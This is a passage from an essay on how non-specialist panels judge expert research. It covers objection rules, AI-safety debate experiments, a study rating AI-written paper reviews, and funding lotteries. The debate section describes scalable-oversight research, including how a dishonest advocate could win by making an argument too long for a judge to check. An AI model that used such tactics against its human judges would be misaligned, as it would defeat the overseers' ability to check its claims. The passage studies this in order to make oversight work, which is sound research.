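| Average the scores | 20 | 0 |
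| Any objection blocks the paper | 8 | 8 |
| Someone checks each objection and is right three times in four | 11 | 2 |
| Someone checks each objection and guesses | 14 | 4 |

The numbers are invented, but the comparison doesn't depend much on them. An auditor of dangerous capabilities might prefer the veto, since a missed flaw is worse than a delay. A conference would probably prefer the checks, since it has to make them for only 20 papers in this example. The conference still needs someone who can tell a good answer from a bad one, and on many panels only the four members who liked the paper are left to do that.

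### Hearing both sides

Those four, like Goldman's novice, are listening to two people who know more than they do. AI safety researchers have studied a version of this problem because they want people to be able to supervise AI systems that know more than their supervisors. In a typical experiment on *debate*, two advocates argue for opposite answers and a less-informed judge picks one.

In 2024 Akbir Khan and colleagues asked human judges questions about stories the judges could not read. Two AI models that had read the story each argued for a different answer, and a program marked which of their quotations appeared in the text. The judges chose the right answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% without help. They did better when the researchers made the debaters more persuasive, which suggests that the truth was easier to argue for in this setting.

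Debate doesn't always work, even with stories. In 2022 Alicia Parrish and colleagues had people write one argument for each of two answers, and judges who read both arguments did no better than judges who read neither. In 2024 Zachary Kenton and colleagues tried debate on a wider range of problems, including mathematics and programming, with weaker AI models as judges. The judges did better with debate than with a single adviser who might be arguing for the wrong answer. They also did clearly better with debate than alone when the debaters could see a text that the judges couldn't, but on the other problems the results of that comparison were mixed.

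Khan's judges lacked information, which genuine quotations supplied. A non-specialist on a review panel has the whole paper but lacks the ability to see what follows from it. Quoting the paper will not settle, for example, whether a direction in a network's activity encodes the order of two names.

Judges' existing opinions can also affect how much a debate helps them. In 2025 Salman Rahman and colleagues tested debate on disputed claims about COVID-19. People who heard two AI advisers argue scored about 10 points higher on accuracy overall than people who heard one adviser. The gain was about 15 points for people with mainstream views and about 5 for sceptics. An AI researcher who already trusts heat maps may likewise benefit less from a debate about them.

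An advocate can also win by making an argument too long to check. If one of its hundred steps is false, the honest opponent may know that the conclusion is wrong but be unable to find the error. In 2025 Jonah Brown-Cohen and colleagues proposed a form of debate that should prevent this, but they support it with a mathematical proof that rests on assumptions about the problem, not with an experiment on human judges.

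In the interpretability debate between Makelov et al. and Wu et al., an outsider could have checked the arithmetic but not settled what counts as an explanation. A panel that hears two advocates should therefore ask them to agree beforehand on a test that would decide the matter. The panel should then judge only the result. If the advocates can't agree on a test, the panel has learned that it can't judge the dispute.

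### An AI model as technical adviser

An AI model may be able to raise objections when a panel has no specialist to do so. Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, report that the AI conference AAAI has already had AI reviewers read all 22,977 papers submitted to its 2026 main track. To test the quality of such reviews, they asked 45 scientists to rate 2,960 separate criticisms of 82 papers in *Nature* and its sister journals. The criticisms came from the journals' own reviewers and from three AI models, which could read the papers' code and search the web.

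The scientists worked in the papers' subfields. They judged whether each criticism was correct, then whether it was significant, then whether it had enough evidence. They also picked the best and worst human reviewer of each paper.

| Reviewer | Criticisms that were correct | Criticisms that met all three standards |
|---|---|---|
| Best human reviewer | 92.3% | 48.2% |
| Worst human reviewer | 79.1% | 36.2% |
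| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 53.1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% | 50.2% |

The AI models made more mistakes than the best human reviewers, but a larger share of their criticisms were worth having. The right-hand column probably overstates how well the models did, though, because they were limited to five criticisms per paper, which favored leaving out small points, while the human reviewers could list every typo. The researchers had also told the models to support each criticism with quotations. The scientists gave full marks to the best human reviewers' criticisms 544 times and to GPT-5.2's 259 times.

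A panel that used GPT-5.2 as its adviser would have to deal with the 14% of criticisms that were wrong. With four criticisms per paper, and if errors are independent, the chance that at least one is wrong is

1 − 0.862⁴ ≈ 0.45

A non-specialist would not learn much by asking a second AI model to check the first. Two AI reviewers made the same criticism in 21% of the possible pairs, compared with 3% for two human reviewers. If the models also share their mistakes, agreement between them adds little.

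Checking whether a human reviewer raised the same point as an AI reviewer doesn't help much in identifying correct criticisms either. The AI criticisms were correct 84.4% of the time when a human had raised the point and 81.8% of the time when none had, a difference that chance could explain.

The models often claimed that a paper had left something out when it hadn't. For example, Claude Opus 4.5 wrote that a study of air pollution had not corrected a known bias in its data, but the paper explained the correction over several lines, with an equation. Anyone can catch this kind of error by asking the authors where the paper addresses the point.

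The most common complaint about the AI reviewers was that they didn't know what was normal in a field. GPT-5.2 criticised a particle-physics paper for not publishing everything an outsider would need to repeat the analysis. The scientist who rated this criticism replied that physicists at the CERN laboratory keep such material internally and don't have to share it, which a non-specialist has no way of knowing.

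In a young field, however, not knowing what is normal can be useful. An adviser who demanded a random-network control when heat maps were new would have broken with the field's custom, and a specialist might have marked the demand as unreasonable. Kim and colleagues' ratings can't show when the AI model was right and the field was wrong.

The specialists also struggled to agree on which criticisms were wrong, and there is little reason to expect non-specialists to do better. Two specialists rated the same 908 criticisms and agreed on whether each was correct 85.8% of the time, but they would have agreed about 80% of the time by chance because they considered most criticisms correct. The published figures imply that when one specialist called a criticism wrong, the other agreed only a little more than a third of the time.

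If an AI adviser raises no objections to a paper, that is weak evidence that the paper is sound. Kim and colleagues also built an automated test of what share of the best human criticisms an AI reviewer finds. None of the 12 models they compared, including newer ones such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, found more than 39%, though each model again made only a few criticisms.

The study deliberately excluded AI papers, so these rates may not apply to work on benchmarks or heat maps. A conference could measure the rates for AI papers by giving the adviser some with planted errors and some that specialists have checked thoroughly. Until then, the safest use of an AI adviser is to raise objections under the rule about objections. The model proposes a fault and the evidence that would remove it, and the authors answer, so the panel never has to rely on the model's judgment. AI models are particularly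 suited to objections about code, which reviewers rarely have time to read. One of the scientists admitted that they don't check code regularly for that reason.

### Drawing lots

Even after taking all the advice it can get, a panel may still have twenty acceptable proposals and money for five. Some funders then draw lots. The Swiss National Science Foundation does this for proposals near the funding line that its panel can't rank. The Health Research Council of New Zealand has gone further with its Explorer grants. The panel only decides whether each proposal qualifies, and the council then chooses among the qualifying proposals at random.

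Whether this wastes information depends on how much the scores contain. Suppose that scores follow a bell curve with standard deviation s, that a panel's average has reliability R, and that two papers' averages differ by d. The probability that the higher-scoring paper is really the better one is

Φ( d√R / (s√(2(1 − R))) )

where Φ(z) is the share of a bell curve that lies below z standard deviations. For NeurIPS in 2014, R was about 0.55, and Cortes and Lawrence's estimates imply that s was about 1.3 points for an average of three reviewers. If two papers were half a point apart, the higher-scoring one was better with a probability of about 61%. At two points apart, the probability was 88%.

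Choosing at random between papers half a point apart therefore gives up a little quality, since 61% is better than a coin toss. In return, the panel avoids spending time arguing over the difference, and a famous name or an attractive figure can't decide the result. Quality here means only what a second committee would prefer. If both committees favor attractive figures, the real loss is smaller, and choosing at random may even give a better result.

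Drawing lots suits a non-specialist panel only if the panel has already removed the unsound work. If 4 of the 20 proposals rest on a method that doesn't do what the applicants think, a draw for five grants will on average fund one of them. An auditor can't use lots at all, because it has to determine whether the developer's test results support the developer's claims.
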